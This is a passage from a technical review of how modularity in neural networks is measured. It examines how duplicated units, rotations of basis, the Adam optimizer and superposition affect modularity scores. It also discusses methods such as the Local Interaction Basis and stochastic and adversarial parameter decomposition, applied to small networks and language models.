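The outputs are the same in every row, but Q rises because the graph leaves out each unit's similarity to itself. A single unit therefore has no connections within its own cluster, and copying the unit adds some. If the graph included self-similarities, Q for this division would be 0.222 for any number of copies, as long as h1 and h2 had the same number. If h1 had more copies than h2, Q would still change because the clusters would have unequal weight.

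Normalizing the similarities solves the rescaling problem but not the problem of copied units. Weight decay doesn't solve it either, because after rebalancing, two copies with halved outgoing weights have the same total penalty as the original unit. An L1 penalty does discourage copies, since it is 41% larger for the two copies than for the one unit.

Weight-based scores change too, but less predictably. Splitting only h1 into two equal copies lowers Q for the tracks from 0.167 to 0.158, and splitting it into ten lowers Q to 0.060. Each copy keeps all of h1's incoming weights, so the first track ends up with more total weight than the second.

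The copies can split the outgoing weights unequally. One copy of h1 could send its output only to y1 and the other only to y2. Their upstream similarity would then be as high as possible, but the similarity between their output sensitivities would be 0, so upstream measures would group them and downstream measures would separate them.

This version also raises doubt about whether a good measure should ignore copies. Reordering or rescaling a unit never changes the effect of removing it, but splitting the unit can. Removing h1 from the original network affects both outputs, while removing one of its specialized copies affects only one. Splitting h2 in the same way gives each output its own hidden units, so researchers can alter one output's units without affecting the other output. The split network is more modular in that sense, even though it computes the same function.

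Exact copies that share the outgoing weights equally bring no such benefit. Lange and colleagues think dropout produces near-copies, and they similarly write that the resulting rise in Q has "little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module.

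## How does the choice of basis change the answer?

Reordering and rescaling keep the units separate, but researchers can also mix them. If a layer has two hidden units, their activations h1 and h2 are the coordinates of a point in a plane, with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes gives the same point new coordinates. A basis is a set of such axes, and in the neuron basis each axis corresponds to a single unit. In a graph built in another basis, each node stands for a mixture of the original units.

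### Rotating two separate tracks

Take the two-track network without ReLUs, with weights of 1 within the tracks and 0 across them. Each hidden unit copies its input, and each output copies its hidden unit. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives two new units:

h1′ = (x1 − x2) / √2 and h2′ = (x1 + x2) / √2

The next layer can undo the rotation:

y1 = (h1′ + h2′) / √2 = x1 and y2 = (h2′ − h1′) / √2 = x2

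Every input still produces the same output, but the scores change. The table assumes independent inputs with variances of 4 and 1.

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q with weights as edges | 0.5 | 0 |
| Highest Q with correlations as edges | 0.5 | 0.138 |
| Correlation between the hidden units | 0 | 0.6 |
| Input sensitivity between the hidden units | 0 | 0 |
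| Output sensitivity between the hidden units | 0 | 0 |

All eight weights now have a size of 0.707, so the tracks are no longer visible in the weight graph, and no partition scores above 0. Smaller rotations lower Q for the tracks by less, to 0.35 at 10 degrees and 0.233 at 20 degrees. Using derivatives as edges would give the same values.

The correlation rises because x1 varies more than x2 and contributes equally to both hidden units. The hidden units have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The best partition of the correlation graph now puts both hidden units in the first track. If the inputs had equal variances, the hidden units would stay uncorrelated.

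The sensitivity measures seem to pass the test, but for the wrong reason. Before the rotation, the dot product of the two rows of derivatives was 0 because the units depended on different inputs. The rows are now (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), so each unit depends equally on both inputs, but the dot product is still 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 because the rows are perpendicular. This result also depends on the weights. If the weight from x1 to h1 had been 2 and the weight from h1 to y1 had been 0.5, the outputs would have been the same, but the rotation would have raised both sensitivities, after normalization, from 0 to 0.6.

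The effect of removing a unit also depends on the basis. In the original network, setting h1 to zero eliminates y1 and leaves y2 unchanged. In the rotated network, setting h1′ to zero turns both outputs into (x1 + x2)/2. A researcher using this test would find two modules in the original network and none in the rotated one.

### Where a nonlinearity fixes the axes

The rotation works because there is no nonlinearity between the two layers of weights, so the second layer can reverse any invertible mixture of the hidden units. A ReLU prevents this. Suppose the inputs are nonnegative and the rotated units have ReLUs. When x1 is larger than x2, the outputs are still correct. When x2 is larger, the ReLU sets the negative h1′ to zero, and both outputs become (x1 + x2)/2. For x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the network outputs 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1.

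Godfrey and colleagues proved a general version of this. A ReLU layer allows only reordering and positive rescaling of its units, and any finite set of directions that these changes leave in place must lie along the units' own axes. Leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, allow the same changes. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify the common practice of studying individual units.

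In one test of this idea, researchers took a small convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and either reordered and rescaled the units in one layer or rotated them at random. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the random rotation.

Another experiment counted how many units in large ImageNet networks responded to a single recognizable concept. Rotating the layer's basis reduced the count in an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a ReLU at that point. Rotation did not reduce the count in a version with that ReLU removed, and it increased the count in a third network that also had no ReLU there. But the networks without the ReLU had far fewer such units in any basis, so removing it changed more than the preferred directions.

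Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tried a harsher version of the first experiment. They took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated its first layer, froze it and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if they had never trained the frozen layers.

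This is good evidence that the neuron basis is privileged, meaning that something about the network makes the units' axes different from other directions. It does not show that there is only one good set of units. Brown and colleagues matched the units of separately trained networks as well as they could and found that making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones. The match improved substantially only when the networks were given the same frozen early layers.

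*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports a more favourable result: the units of different convolutional networks align better than chance, even across architectures and datasets. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, while *Soft Matching Distance* gradually rotated one network's activations and measured how the alignment changed, so units could match better than rotated mixtures of units and still match poorly.

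### Rotations inside a transformer

Transformers contain several places where no nonlinearity acts on individual units. The most important is the residual stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that researchers can rotate the stream without changing a model's outputs if they also rotate all the weights that write to it or read from it. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation must be the same throughout the model, from the weights that turn tokens into activations to those that produce the predictions.

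This works only if the normalization step before each component reads the stream gives the same result whether rotation comes before or after it. RMSNorm meets this condition because it divides the numbers in the stream by their root mean square, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which rotation does change. For example, subtracting the mean turns the activations (1, 1) into (0, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (0, 1.41), and subtracting the mean then gives (−0.71, 0.71), which is not a rotated copy of (0, 0).

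Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm. They move the mean subtraction into the weights before the LayerNorm and each unit's learned scale into the weights after it, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Some versions of RMSNorm also have learned scales, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these can be moved into the next weights too.

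Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to shrink language models. They rotated the stream onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and then deleted the directions that vary least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tests.

A change of basis can drastically alter a modularity score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Fernando and Guitchounts found communities of correlated numbers, uses RMSNorm, so its residual stream can be rotated without changing its predictions. Rotating the stream onto the principal components of the activations at one layer would make every correlation at that layer zero, leaving the graph with no edges there. Comparing the communities with random groups doesn't address this, because the random groups use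 the same axes. Wang's map of connections between components avoids the problem because its edges are cosines, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together.

Attention heads allow even more freedom. A head computes how much one token attends to another by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second. Only the product of the query and key weights affects the result, so researchers can apply any invertible transformation to the query weights and undo it in the key weights without changing the result. The same is true of the value weights, which select the information to move, and the output weights, which write it to the stream. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this freedom as a reason that weights give an "obfuscated view" of what a network computes.

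Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this freedom depends on how a model tracks word order. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position. In these models, any mixture of the query and key weights has to be compatible with those rotations. In a head with 128 dimensions, this cuts the number of values that researchers can choose freely from 16,384 to 128. The rotations don't restrict the value and output weights.

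| Place in the transformer | Changes of basis that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation, applied throughout the model |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Any rotation, after conversion to RMSNorm |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible mixture |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling within fixed pairs of numbers |
| Values and outputs | Any invertible mixture |
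| Feed-forward units with GELU | Reordering only |

*GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the feed-forward units, so this rotation is not on the list. A single modularity score for a whole transformer therefore combines parts where the units' axes matter with parts where they are arbitrary.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a function-preserving change alters a quantity, the quantity belongs to the particular choice of parameters and not to the model. They also show that which quantities pass this test depends on the part of the model. Angles between directions are meaningful in the residual stream, where the only function-preserving changes are rotations, but not among queries and keys, where an invertible linear transformation can change any angle. Normalizing a similarity score corrects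 for rescaled units, but it therefore isn't enough inside an attention head.

### Training favours some directions anyway

Yao and colleagues are right about what the function alone determines. But there is now good evidence that training picks out some directions from the many that would work equally well. If it does, the units' axes reflect something about how the network learned.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these dimensions sometimes took extreme values. This is surprising if the basis is arbitrary, because a strong signal in a random direction would be spread thinly over all the dimensions.

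The effect was measured with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. Activations spread over random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, but randomly rotating them reduced it to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. Rotating the weights of the resulting model barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on its original axes. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned equally well, and kurtosis in the stream was about 3. This left the training algorithm, Adam, as the most likely cause.

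Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes its path depend on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Adam's first step changes both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). If the weights are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again takes equal steps along both of the new axes. Rotating these steps back gives the direction (1, 0), so Adam now changes only the first of the original weights. Gradient descent would move in the direction (1, 0.1) in both cases.

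Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This strongly supports the suspicion for a model of that size. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that calculates the typical sizes of the gradients in a rotated basis, which almost eliminated the extreme values. The cause therefore seems to be the axes that Adam uses, not its use of different step sizes as such.

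The choice of axes can also affect what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of their query and key weights. The pairs remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Two networks that are equivalent before training can therefore end up with different functions, and possibly different modules.

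How much the axes matter depends on the architecture. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that rotating a small GPT-2 model's parameters during training with Adam made it learn significantly worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that rotation harmed transformers, but that a ResNet-50 trained with Adam on ImageNet did about as well with rotation as without it. These rotations mixed the weights themselves, which is a bigger disruption than the residual stream rotations that Elhage and colleagues found harmless.

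A few extreme values don't show that the units' axes are useful for finding modules. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this more directly in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another's, then checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They also better matched brain activity in people reading the same sentences, and features such as grammatical correctness.

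However, de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and that rotation did much better than the original axes for every model and almost every kind of comparison. They call the original axes "partially canonical". The original axes' advantage over random rotations grew during training, from an average of 0.003 to 0.014 across five model sizes, so it is mostly learned. For modularity scores in the residual stream, the original axes are therefore a slightly better choice than random ones, but probably far from the best.

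### A free choice of basis proves too much

The units' axes can hide modules, but searching all possible axes for the highest score can show modules that aren't there. Any single layer of weights looks perfectly modular under some choice of axes.

The mathematical tool is the singular value decomposition. For any matrix of weights W, it finds perpendicular directions in the inputs and perpendicular directions in the outputs such that each input direction affects only one output direction:

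W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and S has one strength for each pair and zeros elsewhere. In the first layer of the original two-track network, the weights are 1 within the tracks and 0.5 across them, so the layer multiplies x1 + x2 by 1.5 and x1 − x2 by 0.5. With these combinations as nodes, no edge crosses between the clusters, and Q for this layer rises from 0.167 to 0.375. It would reach 0.5 if the two strengths were equal.

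This works just as well for weights that have no structure at all. For a layer of 64 units fed by 64 others through random weights, the decomposition gives 64 separate tracks and a Q of about 0.98. Such a score obviously says nothing about the network. (The method also finds tracks in the rotated network above, where the tracks are real, but it could not tell the two cases apart.)

If researchers allow only rotations, having several layers restricts the choice of basis. The hidden units are the outputs of one matrix and the inputs of the next, and the directions that suit the first matrix usually don't suit the second. Allowing any invertible mixture removes this restriction. Researchers can choose input and output directions that separate the network's overall function, then choose as hidden axes the directions that the earlier layers map those input directions onto. Any linear network with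 invertible weight matrices, however deep, then consists of perfectly separate tracks.

Fixing the input and output axes prevents this. If x1 is the number of ducks and x2 the number of shadows, researchers have a reason not to replace them with their sum and difference. If y1 depends on both inputs, no choice of hidden axes can remove every path from x2 to y1. In the rotated two-track network, each output depends on only one input, so some choice of hidden axes separates the tracks completely. Fixing the input and output axes therefore distinguishes the two cases, but in a language model it is less obvious what the meaningful inputs and outputs are.

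Nonlinearities also limit the choice of basis, but only if researchers consider more than one input. For a single input, the derivatives of one layer with respect to an earlier one form a single matrix, and the decomposition makes that matrix look perfectly modular regardless of what the network computes between the two layers. Other inputs switch different ReLUs on and off, which gives different matrices. A single basis will rarely separate all of them into modules, so finding one that does would be evidence of real structure. A defensible method therefore needs a rule for choosing the basis that does more than maximize the modularity score. The Local Interaction Basis is one attempt at such a rule.

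### Units that do several jobs

Even where a nonlinearity privileges the neuron basis, individual neurons may not be the right units to analyze. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

This matters for modularity because a partition assigns every unit to one cluster. Suppose the two-track network has positive inputs, ReLUs and a third hidden unit, h3, which responds to both inputs:

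h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and h3 = x1 + x2

y1 = h1 + h3 − h2 = 2 x1 and y2 = h2 + h3 − h1 = 2 x2

Each output depends on only one input, so the two tracks are separate at the level of features. But h3 has to go into one of the clusters, and the weights needed to cancel the unwanted input also cross between them. With absolute weights as edges, Q for the tracks is 0.08, compared with 0.5 for the network without h3 and the crossing weights.

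A better basis would solve the problem in this example, but real networks may not have one. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A basis for a layer of 64 units has 64 axes, so it cannot have a separate axis for each of 200 features, and rotating the layer would only mix the features differently.

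One response is to use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a larger set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) motivates them partly with polysemantic units and partly with the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect features to line up with units.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the best recent argument for keeping the neuron basis. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They tried several kinds of node, including the units inside the feed-forward layers, the outputs those layers add to the residual stream, and features from sparse autoencoders. A set passed if the model still chose the right verb when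 they fixed every other node at its average, and no longer did when they fixed the set instead.

Circuits built from the units inside the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinearity acts, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layers' outputs, where none does, as the theory of privileged bases predicts. With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoders still did somewhat better than the units. When Arora and colleagues switched to a gradient method that replaces nonlinear steps with linear approximations, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results and the gap closed. Individual units therefore had a poor reputation partly because earlier work examined the layers' outputs, and partly because of the gradients used to select units.

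The same study also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important units, the researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as units for Texas and units for naming a capital. Changing a group's activations usually changed the answer as expected, such as when suppressing the Texas units made the model name another state's capital. Groups of ordinary units can therefore have recognizable functions, at least on one simple task.

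Small circuits can still share units, and de Varda and colleagues stress that a unit can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to several features. But the alternatives have drawbacks too. Arora and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations only approximately and sometimes split one feature into several. Researchers also have to choose how many features to learn and which data to learn them from, so two groups could build different graphs of the same network. If both used the units of the feed-forward layers, they would at least start with the same nodes.

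## Can a measure be built that ignores these arbitrary choices?

Choosing better nodes solves only part of the problem, because researchers also have to choose edges, a scale and a dataset. Since 2022, Lucius Bushnaq and co-authors have tried to derive these choices from what a modular network should be like, instead of borrowing them from network science.

### Measuring what one unit tells another

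The earliest proposal came from the team that began work at AI Safety Camp in 2022 to find out which factors select for modularity. The team listed its requirements before choosing a formula:

- A score belongs to a network together with a partition, and the best partition gives the network's score.
- The score is highest when modules exchange no information, and lowest when every way of dividing the network is equally bad. A single module containing everything does not count as a division.
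- Researchers can apply the measure again inside a module to find smaller modules.
- The score depends on the information flowing through the network, not on its wiring, so a unit that never fires makes no difference.

Weight-based scores fail the last requirement. Ordinary mutual information fails too, because it links the duck and shadow counts even when the two computations exchange nothing. The team therefore proposed running the network on the dataset a second time while setting one unit, B, artificially. The values come from B's usual distribution, but they no longer depend on the input. The information that B sends to another unit, C, is then

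I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ], summed over all values b and c.

Here do(B = b) means that researchers set B to b instead of selecting the inputs on which B has that value anyway.

The formula correctly gives zero for the separate duck and shadow tracks, since setting a unit in one track changes nothing in the other. In the earlier example, c = a − b and the ordinary mutual information between b and c was zero. There, c is only ever 1 or 3 on the data, but setting b produces values of c from 0 to 4. If P(c) comes from the ordinary run, as the team's description implies, then P(c) is zero for the new values and the result is infinite. Taking P(c) from the runs in which b is set gives a more sensible 0.25 bits.

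Joint effects are harder to account for. One example is the earlier unit that is active when exactly one of two others is. Flipping either of those two always flips it, but it is still active half the time, so the formula gives zero. Calculating the information separately for each input and then averaging would give 1 bit.

To get a score from pairs of units, the team suggested splitting the network into two groups in every possible way, measuring the information that the groups exchange in each split, and dividing the average by the minimum. Six units allow 31 splits, but 64 units allow about 9 × 10^18. Because measuring that many is infeasible, the team suggested estimating the average from a sample of splits and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm. It did not settle how to treat very small groups, which exchange little information because they are small. Without some correction,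 a single inactive unit would count as a perfect module and make the score infinite.

The team had checked the formula only on a thought experiment about coin tosses when it published the proposal. Nobody seems to have published a test on a trained network since. The team reported that weight-based and derivative-based scores gave very different results in its early experiments, and that one sometimes indicated significant modularity where the other indicated none.

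### Parameters that make no difference

Bushnaq and colleagues start from the many parameters that don't affect what a network computes. A network is degenerate if its parameters can change in some direction without changing its outputs. They compare outputs only on the training data, so some of these changes would alter the outputs on other inputs. They identify three sources of degeneracy.

| Source | Example in the two-track network | Free directions it can create |
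|---|---|---|
| Linearly dependent activations | If x1 always equals x2, only the sum of the two weights entering a hidden unit matters | One for each unit in the next layer |
| Linearly dependent gradients | If both outputs depend only on h1 + h2, incoming weight can move from h1 to h2 | Up to one for each unit in the previous layer |
| ReLUs that fire on the same inputs | If h1 and h2 are both active on all the data, one layer can mix them and the next can undo the mixture | Two for each pair of units |

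This freedom can change a weight-based score considerably. Suppose x1 always equals x2. Changing the weights into the hidden units from 1 within the tracks and 0.5 across them to 1.5 and 0, or to 0.75 everywhere, would then leave the outputs on the data unchanged. Q for the tracks is 0.333 with weights of 1.5 and 0, 0.167 with the original weights, and 0.083 with 0.75 everywhere.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that, all else being equal, modular networks should be more degenerate. Suppose the loss is w1² × w2² and both parameters are zero. Changing either one alone doesn't raise the loss, but changing both does. The two freedoms interfere, so the network effectively has one parameter instead of none. Parameters in modules that exchange nothing can't interfere in this way, so the freedoms of separate modules add up. If one module sends a value to another, only changes that leave that value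 the same are guaranteed not to interfere.

This matters because singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters, predicts that learning favours degenerate solutions. If the argument is right, training should favour modular networks. But the argument holds the connections between modules fixed, so it leaves out any freedom those connections could add. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous. The theory also describes idealized Bayesian learning, and they had to adapt it for networks that have not reached a minimum of the loss. ImageNet networks were only slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies, which suggests that any preference for modularity is weak, or that the n-cut is bad at detecting it.

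The same reasoning leads to a new way of adding up connections between modules. A connection of strength w counts as

log(w / √ε)

where ε is the increase in loss that researchers are willing to ignore. Connections weaker than √ε count as zero. With ε = 0.0001 and logarithms to base 10, one connection of strength 1 counts as 2, the same as two connections of strength 0.1. If the strengths were simply added, the single connection would count five times as much as the two weaker ones together.

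The comparison depends on ε. With ε = 0.000001, the strong connection counts as 3 and the two weak ones together count as 4, so the network with the weak connections now looks less modular. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem. One option they suggest is basing it on how much the loss varies between networks trained from different random starting points.

### A basis that does not depend on the original axes

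The strength of a connection still depends on the nodes it joins. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose the Interaction Basis, which chooses new directions for each layer in three steps:

1. Find the principal components of the layer's activations and drop any along which the activations are always zero.
2. Rescale the remaining directions so that activations along each have the same average square. This is called whitening. Any rotation of whitened directions is still whitened, so one free choice remains.
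3. Choose the rotation in which the directions' effects on the final outputs are uncorrelated over the dataset, and drop directions with no effect.

The basis gives provably the same result, apart from signs, if an invertible mixture, such as a reordering, rescaling or rotation, is applied to a layer's activations and undone in the next weights. Filan's normalization also fixed the scale of each unit, but it assumed a particular norm for the weights, while whitening takes the scale from the data. The basis also merges copies of a unit, because copies are linearly dependent. It merges them even if they send their outputs to different places, which is a drawback for researchers who want to alter one copy without the other.

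The proof has an exception for directions that are equally important. In the rotated two-track network without ReLUs, where the inputs had variances of 4 and 1, the Interaction Basis recovers the two original tracks. If the variances were equal, all directions in the hidden layer would matter equally, so the method could return any rotation of the tracks.

Correlated data cause a more serious problem. If a network has two separate tracks with no ReLUs, weights of 1, and equally variable inputs, any correlation between the inputs turns the hidden directions into h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. A network that counts ducks and shadows separately would therefore appear to compute their sum and difference. This happens because, as Bushnaq and colleagues show, the basis in a linear network lines up with the principal components of the output. The method therefore still depends on the dataset, although it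 no longer depends on the original axes.

### Testing the idea on trained networks

For their experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues developed the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), which uses a layer's effect on the next layer instead of its effect on the final outputs. They found that the two versions gave similar results and chose the local one because it takes less compute.

LIB starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it centres the activations and whitens their principal components. For every input in the dataset, it then calculates the Jacobian from these directions to the next layer's new directions. It stacks the Jacobians into one large matrix and finds the matrix's singular vectors, which become the layer's new axes. LIB drops any axes that don't affect the next layer and scales the rest by the strength of their effect. One basis has to serve the whole dataset because,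 as explained earlier, a basis chosen for a single input would always produce separate tracks.

Each edge is the root mean square of an integrated gradient over the data. To find modules, the researchers took the logarithm of each edge divided by ε, the smallest edge needed to keep the network accurate. They then used the Leiden algorithm, a fast community-detection method, to search for the partition with the highest Q. They would have preferred to count how many nodes must be removed to disconnect two modules, but this required too much computation, so they describe the analysis as a first proof of concept.

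They compared LIB with ordinary principal components by removing as many of the weakest connections in each basis as they could without making the network noticeably worse.

| Networks | Connections needed with LIB, compared with principal components | Modules found with LIB |
|---|---|---|
| Five transformers trained on addition modulo 113 | Fewer across attention in all five, but fewer across the feed-forward layer in only three | Fairly clear in one, less clear in the others |
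| Five fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Fewer between every pair of layers in all five | A strong path that separates animals from vehicles |
| TinyStories-1M, a language model with 1 million parameters | Fewer in all attention and feed-forward layers | None |
| GPT2-small, a language model with 85 million parameters | Slightly fewer in most feed-forward layers and some early attention layers | None |

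The addition task is a good test because researchers already know how transformers solve it. The network represents numbers as waves of several frequencies and does a similar calculation with each frequency, so each frequency should form its own module. In one network, the clusters mostly separated the three most important frequencies. But the researchers had picked this network because it was the simplest of the five, and they had tuned a setting that affects cluster size. They conclude that the method does not find modules reliably.

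LIB was better than principal components at leaving out irrelevant directions. Between the attention and feed-forward layers of the five networks, the researchers counted 14 principal components that received connections but seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three LIB directions. But the LIB directions were no easier to interpret. In four of the five networks, LIB had no more directions dominated by a single frequency than principal components did.

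The CIFAR-10 results were more encouraging. One network stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy with only 25 connections between each pair of adjacent layers, although 3,600 were possible between the two hidden layers. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. The final layer's direction alone was enough to tell a random animal from a random vehicle 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output.

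Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised the network's accuracy at naming the exact class from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction to separate animals from vehicles, because the change supplies the correct category. But the result identifies one important feature and does not show that the whole network divides into modules.

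LIB brought no substantial benefit on language models. In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. A lack of data may be one reason, since the researchers calculated Jacobians from only 500 passages for GPT2-small, compared with 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. They did not try more passages because they judged that a detailed analysis of modules would still be impossible even if the share of removable connections rose from 80% to 90%.

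LIB's developers suspect that its main assumption is wrong for language models. The method allows a layer no more features than it has dimensions, which would be too few if the superposition hypothesis is right.

### Dividing the weights instead of the units

Parameter decomposition avoids this limit by splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. A weight of 1 could consist of 0.7 from one component and 0.3 from another, so a unit can take part in several computations without belonging to any one cluster.

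*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting a network's weights into components. The components have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it involves few directions in few layers.

The two-track network with negative cross-track weights in its second layer shows what this can achieve. It mixes its inputs and then unmixes them, so y1 is 0.75 x1 and y2 is 0.75 x2, but its weight-based Q is only 0.167. If the inputs are never negative and only one is non-zero at a time, the weights can be divided as follows.

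| Connection | Original weight | Component for x1 | Component for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 to h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 to y1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 to y1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| h1 to y2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| h2 to y2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When x2 is zero, removing its component changes neither output. The two computations are completely separate, but both use h1 and h2, so no partition of the units could describe them.

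Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It keeps only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct components they knew. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components APD found for it pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine 0.996) but were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 ReLU units, and APD found a component for each function. When the 50 units were spread over two layers, more of the components covered two functions instead of one.

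Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results are sensitive to settings such as the number of components to keep, which researchers would not normally know in advance. Its gradient-based estimates of importance can also be wrong, for the reasons described earlier.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to one direction. SPD uses a small auxiliary network instead of gradients to predict how necessary each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then reduces the unnecessary subcomponents by random amounts and penalizes any resulting change in the output. SPD found the correct mechanisms in all the small networks used to test APD, and in two harder ones.

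Removing parts by random amounts is important because two parts can cancel. If one raises an output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. SPD counts both as necessary, while a test that only removed them together would count neither.

### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD removes supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at random and searches for the removals that do the most damage. It also penalizes subcomponents that are necessary on many inputs, which makes it less likely to combine unrelated computations.

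They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of these (2.1%) at each position in a text. The table shows how well different selections reproduced the original model. The last column gives the share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
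|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

A small rise in loss can therefore correspond to a large part of what the model learned. A bigger weakness is that longer searches found much more harmful removals. The KL divergence of the predictions from the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents clearly do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every possible attack, but they do not claim that this one is robust enough.

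They also compared VPD with transcoders, the kind of auxiliary network that Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs. When each method used its standard training goal, VPD reproduced the model better for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the goals were matched, although VPD depended less on the choice of training goal.

The 2.1% figure and Q measure different kinds of modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. A network can meet this definition even if the 205 parts it uses for a given token all interact strongly, so a low percentage does not imply a high Q.

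### What the new methods ignore, and what they add

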